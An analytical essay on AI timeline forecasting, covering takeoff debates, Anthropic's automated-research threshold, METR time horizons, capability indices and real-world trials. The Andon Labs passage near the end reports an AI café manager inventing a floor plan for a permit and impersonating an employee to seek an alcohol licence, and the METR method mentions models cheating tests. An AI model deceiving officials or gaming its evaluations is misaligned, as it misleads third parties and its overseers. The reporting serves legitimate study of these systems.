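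Newman later withdrew part of his objection. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he explained that he had taken "AI researcher" to mean a person with that job title. The forecasters meant their milestone to cover everything that researchers and engineers do to improve AI, including any work that would otherwise slow progress. An AI that meets this definition leaves no slow human step to limit the speedup. But an AI with such broad abilities may take longer to build, and people have to build it without its help. Newman said he might therefore expect the milestones later, rather than a smaller speedup once AI reached them.

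Newman proposed tracking, before a SAR exists, how much AI speeds up each task in AI research. If AI gives at least modest help with a steadily growing range of tasks, the obstacles he described are probably not holding progress back. If it helps a lot with the same few tasks and needs as much supervision as before, the *AI 2027* forecast was too optimistic. Anyone using this indicator would first need a list of all the tasks, and in 2025 Newman knew of no serious attempt to make one.

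### From AI research to everything else

The AI Futures Project treats the move from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as another milestone of AI research. If that is right, evidence that AI is automating AI research is also evidence that TED-AI will come soon. Tadepalli wrote in November 2026 that people with long timelines usually reject this link because they think collecting data in other fields may hold AI back.

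Newman had described how that could happen. Law, business planning and technical research may each need their own training data and ways of judging answers, probably with help from experts. If nobody can tell quickly whether an answer is good, a company can't use it to improve a model quickly, however fast its AI researchers work. If doctors need a year to find out whether a treatment plan worked, for example, a thousand automated researchers could study many plans at once but would still wait a year for each round of results.

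In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman quoted two reasons Lifland gave to expect research skill to carry over to other fields. First, an AI that can handle long projects in many different situations has learned general skills, such as planning, that should work elsewhere. Second, once AI learns from less data than people need, it can pick up a new field very quickly. Lifland also pointed out that a coding project that takes months has few intermediate results that anyone can easily check, so an AI that masters such projects has already learned to work without clear feedback.

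Lifland's reasons are strongest for fields whose knowledge people have already written down and weaker where the data doesn't exist yet, because even an AI that needs only ten examples has to obtain them.

The gap between a SAR and TED-AI also depends on how much a SAR can do. Greenblatt argued that a SAR would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision, because AI research draws on so many skills. In that case TED-AI might follow soon, but the SAR would be harder to build. If a narrower AI can do the research, a SAR could arrive earlier but have much more to learn before reaching TED-AI.

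Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear right answers will hold AI back, but hasn't thought about it enough to take a side. His point is that METR's report on Anthropic could raise estimates of how likely a SAR is, but contains no evidence about whether a SAR would lead to TED-AI within a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the report raises two readers' probability of a SAR in 2027 from 20% to 50%. One of them thinks a SAR would have an 80% chance of leading to TED-AI within a year, so their probability of getting both rises from 16% to 40%. The other puts that chance at only 10%, so their probability of getting both rises from 2% to 5%. Newman suggested looking at whether AI becomes as useful in other jobs as it is in AI research, which would be more direct evidence about whether a SAR would lead to TED-AI.

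### Gradual change before AGI

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build very powerful AI that transforms the world. Specifically, he predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3% that Christiano took as normal. He gave about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

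A gradual takeoff need not come late. Christiano argued that weaker AI would have large effects before superintelligence arrived, so a slow takeoff would bring those effects sooner. If growth began to climb in 2027, the four-year doubling of world output could be over by 2031. But his view conflicts with some very early dates. For output to double within 2028 alone, the four-year doubling would have had to begin around 2024, and growth since then has been far too slow. Someone could still expect TED-AI in 2027 and agree with Christiano if they thought the economy would take several years to respond.

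Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, responded to the essay in a discussion published on the forum (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that every powerful AI will have slightly weaker predecessors but denied that those predecessors must have nearly as much effect. He gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, which could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did but was not a slightly weaker source of power at that point. He also thought regulation could keep weaker AI from changing much. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if most of the time is spent waiting for approval.

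Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what human evolution shows. Chimpanzees have brains broadly like ours but have had far less effect on the world, which suggests that a small improvement can have an enormous effect. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build an economy, so that ability could jump without warning. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought the example still showed that a modest change in design can make a system capable in many fields at once, and he thought AI developers might find such a change before weaker AI had spread through the economy.

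The disagreement matters to anyone hoping that economic data will give a warning. If Christiano is right, several years of extraordinary growth will come before the most powerful AI, and that growth should appear even earlier in AI companies' revenue. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its usual trend until AI abruptly ended the world, in which case growth figures would show nothing unusual beforehand.

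## The case that no indicator will settle it in advance

Yudkowsky's doubts about economic warnings are part of a broader argument in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that no sign short of AGI itself will convince everyone that AGI is near. He allowed that there would be evidence, but thought informed people would keep disagreeing about what it meant, so anyone who waited for them to agree would wait too long.

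### What a fire alarm does

The essay opens with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who asked students to complete a questionnaire while the room began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three didn't react, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students on their own responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. People tried to look calm while they checked whether anyone else was worried, so everyone saw only calm people.

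Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm works mainly by letting people know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will think them foolish for leaving. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire, because so many alarms are false, but people who hesitate over smoke will leave when the alarm rings. A fire alarm for AGI would likewise require people to see the sign and know that others accepted it.

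### Why the signs stay arguable

Inventors have misjudged how close their own inventions were. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two. The date depends on what the best-informed team knows, and most experts aren't on that team.

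Wright and Fermi show that an expert's sense of difficulty can be a poor guide to timing. Their predictions are memorable because they were so wrong, so these two cases don't show how often experts make this mistake.

Achievements are also hard to interpret. The first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Yudkowsky thought the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov mostly showed that a program could play superb chess without general techniques. He considered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, better evidence of progress because its methods were more general. But he couldn't tell whether it meant AGI within ten years, because nobody has observed many civilisations at that stage and recorded how long each then took to build AGI.

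Yudkowsky also doubted that confident forecasts came from any model of progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. They suggested a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Systems then scored 50 to 60%, and within months a new one reached about 70%. The prediction still stood, but his point was that people who can rule things out for decades should find it easy to do so for two years.

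One part of his argument now looks doubtful. He expected that people would feel able to say AGI was ten years away only when it was very near. By late 2026 forecasters were openly discussing timelines of one or two years, so either AGI is very near or he overestimated how embarrassed people would be to make such forecasts. But people still disagree about when AGI will arrive. He imagined late doubters pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. AI now can, and people who think AGI is far off point to other abilities it lacks.

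### Why Yudkowsky would not wait

Yudkowsky was writing mainly for people who wanted to postpone work on AI alignment until AGI was closer. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it immediately. Someone with a schedule for the work could reasonably leave some tasks for later, but Yudkowsky thought most people who said "later" had no schedule.

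As a test, he suggested that anyone who felt too uncertain to act imagine believing that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and that everyone else on Earth believes it too and supports a certain policy. If acting feels much easier in that scenario, uncertainty about the date wasn't the real obstacle. If the whole world ever did agree, plenty of people would already be working on the problem, so someone who had waited until then would be too late to help much.

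The argument is strongest for preparations that cost little if AGI turns out to be far away. For expensive ones, such as halting a profitable line of research, better evidence about the date is worth having. But a person or a government can decide in advance how likely AGI must be before they act, without needing everyone else to accept the same estimate, so indicators can be useful even if none of them ever works as an alarm.

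### Estimates from brains and evolution

A forecaster might hope to avoid arguments about signs by calculating the date from something measurable. Estimates based on biology start from a natural process that produced intelligence, such as one human lifetime of learning or all of evolution. The forecaster uses the computation in that process to estimate how much an AI would need, then works out when a company will have that much, as Cotra and Kokotajlo did in their 2023 dialogue. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform ten trillion operations a second. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Cotra's later report for Open Philanthropy combined several such starting points, or "anchors". The report gave "transformative AI" a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost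 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a post on Astral Codex Ten.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) called estimating AGI's arrival from the brain's computation a trick that never works. He argued that the computation AGI needs depends on how the AI works, which nobody yet knows, and that an AI need not use computation the way a brain does. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI would arrive in the year a computer could first draw 20 watts. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late, partly because new methods would probably need less computation than her calculation allowed for.

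How soon AGI arrives depends heavily on how much computation it needs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it needs a million times as much as the largest training run so far, and the amount companies can afford grows tenfold every two years. They would reach the requirement in 12 years. The wait would fall to six years if a new method needed only a thousandth as much, and rise to 18 if the original estimate was a thousand times too low.

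In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman defended giving computation the most weight. Computation had grown far more than the number of researchers over the history of AI, and he thought it explained more of the progress. Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, asked whether an old-fashioned chatbot could match GPT-3 if it had more computing power. Christiano's figures for chess help explain why they disagreed. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computing power than the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than 1,000 times, which makes hardware look more important. But if the target is the 2015 standard, software looks far more important, because the old programs can hardly reach that level with any amount of computing power. A calculation based on hardware is therefore most useful while existing methods keep improving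 with scale, and it can't predict when a new method will arrive.

The word "never" was also unfair to Moravec. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI for 2010. Kokotajlo checked Moravec's book and found that he expected affordable computers to match the brain's power in about 40 years, and seemed to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within 50, or by about 2038. Many forecasters no longer consider that date early. Even if Moravec turns out to be right, that will be only one success, and it could be luck.

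### An ability that people can't scale

Many takeoff indicators measure how much extra progress AI companies get from extra research work. The aim is to predict whether automated researchers could set off a software-only takeoff, a rapid and self-sustaining improvement in AI through better algorithms without more chips. In a reply to *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a LessWrong post about such indicators, one commenter argued that they may be measuring the wrong thing, because a takeoff may depend on some mental ability that humanity has hardly been able to increase but that AI can.

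The commenter suggested that AI might learn to produce good designs from far fewer experiments, train itself in skills that are useless at first but build on each other over a million steps, or quickly invent theories that people would have needed a thousand years to reach. Studying human researchers would reveal little about any of these. The commenter compared this to counting the years from 2010 until COVID-19 appeared, which wouldn't help anyone estimate how quickly the disease spreads once it exists.

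If this is right, an AI that fails to start a takeoff shows only that its level of ability isn't enough. For example, suppose someone gives a 60% chance that one of the next ten levels will start a takeoff, 6% for each, and a 40% chance that none will. After three levels have passed without a takeoff, the chance that one of the remaining levels will start one is still 51%. After six it is 38%, and after nine it is 13%. Over the same nine levels, the chance that the very next level will start a takeoff rises from 6% to 13%, because fewer levels remain. The commenter added that by the time the overall probability had fallen a long way, companies would have so many more chips that a takeoff might no longer be clearly due to software alone.

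The post's author agreed that human research would be weak evidence about the later part of a takeoff. But early on, automated researchers may resemble a very large human workforce, especially if people still manage them. If extra work of that kind brings too little progress to keep research accelerating, a takeoff is less likely to start. The author also expected evidence from AI itself as companies automated more of their research. The commenter replied that the important part begins only when AI can scale the hidden ability.

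The author's answer works if a takeoff has to build up from ordinary research, but not if a new ability can start one by itself. Nobody has identified such an ability, and the possibility that one exists is no reason to expect it soon. The commenter's argument also applies only while research isn't accelerating. If research starts to speed itself up before such an ability appears, people should be able to measure the acceleration.

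### A threshold set in advance

Anthropic has come close to defining an alarm in advance. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and the version in force since 8 July includes a threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet it is to build a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can also meet it without such a model if it observes or expects all of the following:

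- Capabilities improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline pace. For the baseline, Anthropic considers both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help.
- AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress will probably accelerate further.

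A threshold based on pace can detect a speedup that happens before AI replaces the researchers. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of such a speedup and for relying on a weak staff survey.

The wording did not produce agreement. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one set of figures in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Yet according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers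 at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

The answer then changed within days. On 2 November Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. She works at METR but had seen only the redacted version of its report on Anthropic. On 9 November Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it didn't think the model had met the threshold. The next day it revised the prospectus to say that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

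These statements can all be consistent, because one concerns a single model and another a forecast. People can also disagree about which past rate to use as the baseline. Suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year, with one sustained period at 12, and now improve by 20. Progress is then twice as fast as the usual past rate, but only about 1.7 times as fast as in the sustained period. The cause is also in dispute. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, asked whether Anthropic was simply getting the same boost from training reasoning models that OpenAI had got a year earlier.

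Outsiders can do little to settle this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and even METR's staff, who could see it, thought much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress hadn't sped up, and he wants Congress to subpoena the full report. Insiders can miss an acceleration too. Zinner points out that Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had previously failed to notice one until afterwards. By the time faster progress shows up in a new model's scores, the research behind that model is finished.

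So far this supports Yudkowsky. The company with the best data had defined a sign in advance, and experts still disagreed about whether it had appeared. Anthropic also did not announce its decision in a way that would create common knowledge. AP (2026) reported METR's findings on the day they came out, but Zinner found no announcement of the company's own decision on its news or policy pages. Even if everyone had accepted that the threshold was met, they could still have disagreed about when AGI would arrive, because the threshold is for faster research.

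But the dispute over the threshold makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The difference between 1.97 and 2 determines whether Anthropic has met its definition, but it should hardly affect anyone's timeline. Evidence can change forecasts a lot without settling the argument, as METR's estimate did with several of them.

Yudkowsky also complained that nobody who proposed an alarm had said which projects should begin when it went off. Anthropic has partly answered him with its plans for this stage, which include recording critical development work, using AI to watch for threats from staff and AI systems, and testing its models' alignment more systematically. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

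On 30 November, twenty days after Anthropic said it had met the threshold, it paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The timing doesn't show that the threshold prompted the pause. Pausing releases doesn't by itself stop a company from using its newest models for research, which is where the acceleration happens.

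## Do benchmark trends measure progress towards AGI?

Anthropic's threshold requires AI progress to have doubled in speed, and checking this requires a measure of how capable each model is. Most such measures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to one model after another. Most benchmarks contain only tasks that a computer can mark, whereas AGI in Newman's sense has to do almost all economic work. A steady trend in benchmark scores therefore measures progress towards AGI only if AI's other abilities improve along with the scores.

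### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses an AI's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear test of success.
2. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an estimate if METR has no reliable times.
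3. Each model attempts every task six times. Staff look for runs in which it cheated the test or ran out of its budget.
4. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the chance of success for each task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

Such a curve has the form *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon (the task length at which *p* is 50%), and *b* is how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer.

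A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. For long tasks, METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many copies of the AI could divide them up.

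Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. The change was gradual. In August 2025 Greenblatt put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

Models then began to exceed what the tasks could measure. Version 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January, has 228 tasks, up from 170, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. When a model fails only a few tasks, those few determine where the curve crosses 50%. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

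In November Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on version 1.1, had found the same rate in January but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. It hadn't slowed by November, though the new measurements are less reliable than the old ones because most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

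Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the time horizon more than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with several different treatments of those estimates. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. METR would then have recorded those tasks as shorter than they are for a typical expert, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

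### Extrapolating the trend

The number of doublings between two time horizons is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours. Reaching a working month (about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long) would take 3.4 doublings, and reaching a working year (about 2,000 hours) would take 7.

| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait if each takes 4 months | Wait if each takes 7 months |
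|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7 | 28 months | 49 months |

The further away the target is, the more the doubling time matters. Assuming a doubling time of seven months instead of four adds 10 months to the wait for a month-long horizon and 21 months to the wait for a year-long one. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than 16 hours, reaching either target takes 1.2 more doublings, or about five months at the four-month rate.

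A time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 would grow to 45 hours in six months at the faster rate, or 29 hours at the slower one. The 40-hour working week reported in November is therefore closer to the faster trend, though METR had changed its tasks in between. If the horizon then doubles every four months, it would reach a working month after eight months and a working year after 23.

A forecaster can't work out from this arithmetic which horizon would amount to AGI. Anyone who uses the trend to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive has to choose a horizon length on other grounds.

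### Why the horizon can mislead

Wiblin accepts the trend but gives four reasons why it is less impressive than it sounds.

The tasks cover a narrow range, mostly well-specified programming, cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, which may be what AI does best. A computer can check the results, so companies can train a model by letting it make many attempts and rewarding the ones that work (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards). METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in programming and doubles every four months, that field is about 27 months behind. If it doubles more slowly than in programming, the gap keeps growing.

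Coding is also only one part of AI research, and it takes up less of researchers' time as AI does more of it. Wiblin thinks AI might lag by many years on long, messy tasks in other parts of the job. We can't rule this out from the time horizon because METR's original tasks don't include that kind of work.

The horizon also depends on whom METR times. These people don't know the code when they start a task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Wiblin thinks that in some cases an employee who worked on the same software every day might need only a tenth of the time. Measured against that employee, a 16-hour horizon would be 1.6 hours. The growth rate would be the same, but every milestone would come 3.3 doublings later, or about 13 months at the faster rate.

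Wiblin's last caution is that a 50% success rate is too unreliable for a company that wants to replace its staff. With *b* set to 1 for simplicity, an AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. Its horizon would have to double 6.6 more times before it could complete 16-hour tasks 99% of the time. Repeated attempts would help only with tasks the AI completes some of the time. GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

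I think the narrowness of the tasks is the most serious of these problems. Less favourable human times or a stricter success rate would shift the dates by a year or two if horizons kept growing at the same rate. But if AI's performance on untidy work improves at a different rate, we can't estimate when AI will be able to do that work by extrapolating METR's trend.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

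The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of tasks. Epoch AI combines scores from about 40 benchmarks into the index. It assumes that each model has a single level of capability and each benchmark a single level of difficulty, then finds the values that best fit all the scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models have taken overlapping sets of those tests.

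However, equal steps on the index may not represent equal gains in intelligence. On a standard S-shaped curve, an AI model whose capability matches a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Increasing its capability by one unit raises its score to 73%, and another unit raises it to 88%. The statistical model treats those two steps as equal, but nothing outside the statistical model shows that they are. A claim that capabilities are improving twice as fast therefore depends partly on how the index spaces its units.

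The ECI rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, and Wiblin reports that it has risen two to three times as fast since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Epoch found that, within a few months, companies did more reinforcement learning and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computation to answer each question. Because these changes came so close together, it is hard to tell which one caused the acceleration. METR also found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but that finding concerns a later speedup and relies partly on the company's internal version of the index (AECI).

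Epoch also built an index from one benchmark, WeirdML V2, and found no acceleration. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests this is because companies haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. If so, the acceleration since 2024 partly reflects what companies chose to train for. The agreement between the ECI and time horizons would also be less reassuring, since the same training could have raised both.

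### Pretraining loss

Benchmarks become less useful for measuring progress as models master them. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), proposed measuring progress by a language model's loss, or log-perplexity, which doesn't hit a ceiling in the same way. A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. Its loss is the average penalty for its predictions on text it hasn't seen, and the penalty is smaller when the model gave the correct continuation a higher probability. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

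Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct continuation rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

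The slow period is a reason not to rely on loss alone. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. In those years models learned to reason at length and time horizons grew many times longer. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining and doesn't affect the loss. Anthropic's chief science officer makes the same point about loss (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

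In 2026 the measures diverged in the other direction, when loss broke sharply from its trend but the ECI and METR's capability index, the MCI, did not. METR's researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output, so a better base model doesn't always bring a matching gain in test scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) points out that this is only a hypothesis, from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

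The break may also be a delayed catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 similarly. This would explain the break without AI having sped up the research. Averaged over the period since GPT-3.5, loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

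The shape of the graph may also be an artefact. OpenAI admits that the sample of text was small, and the company has changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can alter the score. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

I find the catch-up explanation plausible enough that the sevenfold figure shouldn't shorten anyone's timeline by much yet. New models in 2027 will help test it. A catch-up should end, so if the explanation is right, loss should soon return to a slower decline. If loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year for several more models, catch-up will be a poor explanation.

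### What the mathematical results show

Newman's indicators for reasoning models included further improvement and gains that carry over beyond mathematics and code. The models have continued to improve at mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score on its top level, Tier 4, was about 5% when that level launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate good models from better ones.

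*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that covers many academic subjects, and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, so the test conditions may explain some of the difference.

These scores show the continued improvement that Newman was looking for. Humanity's Last Exam covers a broader range of subjects, but its questions also have answers that someone can mark, so neither benchmark tests whether the gains carry over to work without clear answers.

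New mathematical results bear on a different claim, that AI only reproduces what people have already worked out. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Wiblin, the model listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and worked through them until one succeeded. That method used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics and was so laborious that a human mathematician had started on it and given up.

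Wiblin didn't change his timeline, because all the ingredients were already in the literature and OpenAI hadn't revealed how much computing power it had spent on problems the model failed to solve. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, Gebru and Bender argued more generally that AI companies' mathematical results were less new than they looked.

Two proofs from the autumn make that objection harder to sustain. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also proved with AI.

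The proofs refute the claim that AI produces nothing new. AI may only be recombining existing ideas, but Wiblin observes that human mathematicians also usually work by applying familiar tools to new problems. A stronger objection is that people had already posed these questions and knew what would count as an answer, so the proofs don't show that AI can decide which question is worth years of work, or recognise an important result in a field where nobody can check it quickly.

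Anyone whose long timeline depended on AI being unable to have original ideas should therefore shorten it. The proofs matter less to someone who thinks messy work is the obstacle. They are also better evidence about AI research than about most jobs. Finding a new training method is partly like solving a mathematical problem, because researchers can test whether the method produces a better model for the same cost. For this reason, Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that AI might discover more efficient learning algorithms even while it remains weaker at other work.

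### Evidence from untidy work

Most jobs involve deciding what to do as well as doing it, and the results may take months to appear. Researchers have tried to measure how AI handles such work, in tests that use anything from realistic documents to a real café.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval: well-defined tasks from 44 professions | Best models beat people about 40% of the time (September 2025) | AI graders prefer the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time (mid-2026) |
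| Vending-Bench 2: run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $1,000 at the end (mid-2025) | About $10,000 (mid-2026) |
| Harvey LAB: realistic legal tasks | GPT-5.4 completes none (March 2026) | GPT-6.2 completes about 16% (November 2026) |
| METR's evaluation-design task | Every model "clearly below the bar" (a year earlier) | Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" (November 2026) |

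AI did best on GDPval, which also has the most clearly defined tasks, because a professional specified each one in advance. The newer GDPval results come from AI graders, which may score AI more generously than a human panel would. METR had models design tests of AI for its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

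Wiblin says that no existing evaluation can show whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or messy ones. One reason, illustrated by the vending machine benchmark, is that the answer depends on how improvement is measured. The benchmark's creators think a good human player would make more than $60,000. AI closed only about 15% of the dollar gap in a year, but its earnings grew tenfold, and at that rate they would pass $60,000 in a little over nine months. Some recent models have also earned less because developers trained them to behave more ethically, which rules out the most ruthless tactics.

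Models have done less well on real projects. The AI Village gives models goals in the outside world, such as raising money or organising an event. Over a year or two they raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 of merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment and attracted 23 to an event in a San Francisco park. Earlier models lost track of their tasks, while later ones kept to them but spent too much time planning.

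Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. At the café, the AI hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and sold $10,378 of coffee and pastries. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application, impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mainly because of rent. The shop's AI manager handled daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy.

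Losing money is weak evidence, since most new cafés fail under human owners too. The kind of mistake is more informative, because a competent manager might choose a bad location but would be unlikely to invent a floor plan. These results date from July 2026 or earlier, so they don't show how the models released that autumn would perform.

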